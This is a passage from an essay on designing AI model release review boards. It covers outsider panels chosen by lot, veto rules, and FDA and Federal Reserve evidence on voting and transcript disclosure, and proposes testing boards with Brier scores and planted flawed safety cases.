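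The second panel would review only models of a new kind, for which the regular reviewers' experience is least reliable. Drawing members at random, as the IETF does for its nominating committee, stops the company from choosing a sympathetic panel for a particular release. But whoever vets the pool still decides which views can be represented on the panel. If ten of the 40 people in the pool could notice what the insiders miss, a panel of five would include at least one of them 78% of the time. If only four could, the chance would be 43%.

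Requiring two objections to block a release makes more sense on this panel than on a mixed one, because no member is the only outsider. If all five members lack the insiders' blind spot and have the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, this rule would block 47% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. A one-person veto would block 83% of dangerous models and 23% of safe ones.

The regular board shouldn't be the only judge of whether a model is new, since a board with a blind spot may miss what is new about it. The company could set some triggers for calling the second panel in advance, such as the first model to cross a capability threshold or the first to use a new training method. Any one member of the regular board could also have the right to call the panel.

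### Secrecy, speed and scarce expertise

The most serious objection to outside members is that they might leak a model's weaknesses or the company's methods. Gomez and colleagues accept that access to technical information improves a review but makes a leak more likely. They suggest giving different reviewers different levels of access, letting them work in a secure room, and limiting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve. These measures reduce the risk, but they may keep reviewers from seeing what they most need, such as the staff's internal messages.

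Speed is a problem too. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, but Google's council planned four meetings a year and Axon's board had two. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, requires at least eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and normally two days for remote ones. A panel that first met after OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating would have had two days to read the evidence.

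Much of the work can happen earlier, however. Campos and colleagues recommend working out how harm could occur, and setting the thresholds a model must meet, before the final training run. Only measurement and an open-ended search for unexpected dangers would then remain. Setting thresholds early also helps a release board because members choose them before anyone knows which one would delay the launch. The company could vet the pool for the panel chosen by lot, and hold the draw, while the model is still in training.

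Few people have the necessary expertise, and Schuett and colleagues expect them to be much harder to recruit full-time than part-time. But part-time members have less time to study a complicated case. One outside board serving several companies could gain experience faster, but it could also spread the same blind spot to all of them, much as a single ethics board can apply one mistaken precedent at every site of a study.

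### How ballots change the discussion

The calculations so far assume that members vote based only on what they noticed before the meeting. In practice they talk first, and an outsider may persuade the others. The best evidence on how voting rules affect such discussions comes from the FDA, which asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult new drugs and devices.

Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud one after another and gave their reasons as they went. Since then they have voted simultaneously and explained their votes afterwards. The change did not make the ballot secret, as Urfalino and Costa (2010) point out in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*.

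*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous under the old rule, compared with 26% under the new one, or 32% after adjusting for differences in the products, questions and members. Under the new rule, discussions also covered a wider range of subjects, and members shared speaking time more equally and put more of their questions to one another. The wider discussion accounts statistically for about half of the fall in unanimity. The study's explanation is that members who must vote without seeing their colleagues' votes have more reason to find out beforehand what those colleagues know.

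The study also followed what happened to the drugs:

| | Voting one at a time | Voting together |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that committees recommended | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drugs approved without the FDA's strongest warning that later received it | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

Committees recommended slightly more drugs under the new rule, but fewer of those drugs had problems. This suggests that the committees became more accurate, since committees that had only become stricter would have recommended fewer drugs.

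Only 11 drugs were withdrawn in all, so the difference in withdrawals could be chance. Recent drugs have also had less time for problems to emerge, although the difference in warnings remained after adjusting for this. More seriously, the committees all switched within a short period, which leaves no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules over the same years. The change in voting procedure seems unlikely to have cut later warnings by almost three-quarters on its own.

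Visiting members may benefit most from the whole board voting at the same time. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated that in 9% of the votes cast one at a time, members followed earlier voters against their own assessment. Temporary members were more prone to this than standing members. An outsider who joins a release board for one case is in a similar position, and the board needs that member's independent view most.

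In the FDA transcripts, however, committees whose members had attended more meetings together discussed a wider range of information. Members may speak more freely among people they know. Committees with a wider mix of professions also had broader discussions. So did committees whose members had larger financial conflicts of interest, possibly because those members knew the product well. These findings are associations, and a broad discussion can still end in a wrong decision, but they are a reason to keep some insiders and veterans alongside the newcomers.

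Simultaneous ballots don't remove the influence of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on an FDA panel for heart devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at the same time. Perhaps the early speakers had already persuaded the others, so a member with doubts who spoke late had little chance of changing anyone's mind.

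### When outsiders can read the transcript

A company also has to decide who may read the board's discussions. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provides an unplanned test of disclosure. Its members believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings. In October 1993 the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish all of them, with a five-year delay for new ones.

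Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, following 19 people who were members when it happened. In the part of the meeting where members discuss what to do about interest rates, the average member's behaviour changed as follows:

| | Change after October 1993 |
|---|---|
| Words spoken | +30% |
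| Numbers mentioned | +45% |
| Separate statements | −16% |
| Questions asked | −29% |

Members seem to have prepared more and debated less. Some of the fall in statements may be due to the Federal Reserve's light editing of the transcripts, which began after 1993 and could have removed short interjections. The economy also changed over those years.

To get around these problems, Hansen and colleagues compared less experienced members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have more reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. In the discussion of the economy, for which everyone prepares, the newer members used more numbers and covered more topics after the change, relative to their experienced colleagues. In the more spontaneous discussion of interest rates, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less language associated with dissent.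 Yet their colleagues, especially Greenspan, took up their topics more than before. The researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation mattered at least as much as the harm from conformity.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less likely to voice dissent from the chair once their debates were published. Even so, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, estimate that members made the right recommendation more often overall when they knew the public would read their words. In their model, members who want to look competent and unbiased suppress their usual leaning towards higher or lower rates. Publication improved recommendations in recessions, but secrecy did better in booms. These estimates depend on the model, because nobody directly observes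 which interest rate would have been right.

Dissent may reduce a member's influence even when meetings are private. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2026) examines the committee's meetings from 1966 to 1990, before members knew the transcripts would become public. Members who formally dissented had less influence on decisions at later meetings. The researchers interpret this as punishment, but members whose views had drifted from the majority might have lost influence anyway. The chair, by contrast, got almost exactly the interest rate he had asked for.

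### Rules for the meeting

Each member should first read the file alone and write down their estimate of the chance of serious harm, the main reason for it and what evidence would change it. Grant reviewers often revised their scores after seeing other people's, so a board that starts with a discussion has no record of what members thought independently. Members should record the estimate separately from their vote, so that the record shows whether they disagree about the danger or about how much risk to accept.

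Someone outside the panel could then circulate the reasons without the names, estimates or votes. This follows the advice in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* to "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". Leaving out the names also gives a junior employee's point the same chance of attention as a co-founder's.

Outsiders and the newest members should speak first and the chair last. The study of seating supports giving early turns to people whose doubts might otherwise come too late, and the chair's dominance at the Federal Reserve is a reason for the chair to wait. No published trial appears to have tested this order on a release board. Speaking first could pressure a newcomer who hasn't yet understood the case, which is another reason for members to write down their views beforehand.

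After the discussion, members should vote at the same time and under their own names, then explain their votes. Anyone who demands a further review should state in writing what the danger is and what evidence would settle the matter, as an IETF director who blocks a standard has to do. This gives the demand an end point, so a member can't use it to delay a release indefinitely.

The directors who can stop the release should get the full record, including every dissent, not just the chair's summary. The public could get the votes and the main reasons, with security-sensitive details removed, but not a word-for-word transcript. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that publishing every word discourages questions, and members might then move their real discussion off the record. To protect dissenters, the people who want to launch the model should have no say in which members are reappointed.

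### How a company could test its board

Most of these rules rest on evidence from other institutions, but a company could test them on its own board. The easiest way is to score members' predictions. Before each release, members could give probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as whether outside testers will defeat a safeguard within 30 days. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If testers defeat the safeguard, a member who said 20% scores 0.64 and one who said 70% scores 0.09. The company would average each member's scores over many questions.

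Committees seem to give good forecasters more influence even without formally scoring them. *Policy by Committee* (Laarits, Matthies and colleagues, 2025) found that the Federal Reserve's committee gave more weight to members whose recent forecasts had been accurate. In the paper's theoretical model, this improves decisions if the data are informative and the members understand the economy in different ways. If the data are noisy, the committee overreacts to them. A release board gets plenty of data about safeguards and almost none about catastrophes, so it could use forecast scores to show members where they are overconfident, but shouldn't use them to weight votes.

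Planted test cases measure detection more directly. A separate team would write safety cases with known flaws and mix them with sound ones. The team would then count the flaws the board catches and the sound cases it wrongly questions, which separates accuracy from leniency. Someone outside the board must know which cases are planted, so that no real release depends on one.

Outsiders should write at least some of the planted flaws. If insiders wrote them all, the five insiders in the worked example could catch 83% of them and still miss more than half of the real flaws.

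A few planted flaws can expose a very weak board but can't rank similar ones. If a board caught two flaws out of ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%, which would rule out a claim that it catches 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the all-insider board (42%) and the board with one outsider (57%), a company would need to plant about 170 flaws for each board. Several companies could reach that number sooner by sharing cases and results.

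Random assignment could show whether a rule or a type of reviewer causes a difference in release decisions. A company could randomly choose which members see a case first, who speaks first, or whether an outsider takes part. For a real release, two panels could judge the same file separately, and the company could follow the stricter verdict so that the experiment never makes a release less safe.

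The same method could measure the effect of long service. Comparing whole releases would take decades, as the patent figures showed, but a safety case contains many separate judgements. Suppose the company makes ten releases a year, each with 20 scenarios for how harm could occur, and randomly assigns each scenario to a veteran or a newcomer for a first written opinion. In two and a half years it would collect 500 opinions, enough to detect a gap like the one between new and long-serving patent examiners if the scenarios were unrelated. It would need more in practice, because scenarios from the same release resemble one another. The company would also need to plant flaws in some scenarios to learn which group is more accurate.
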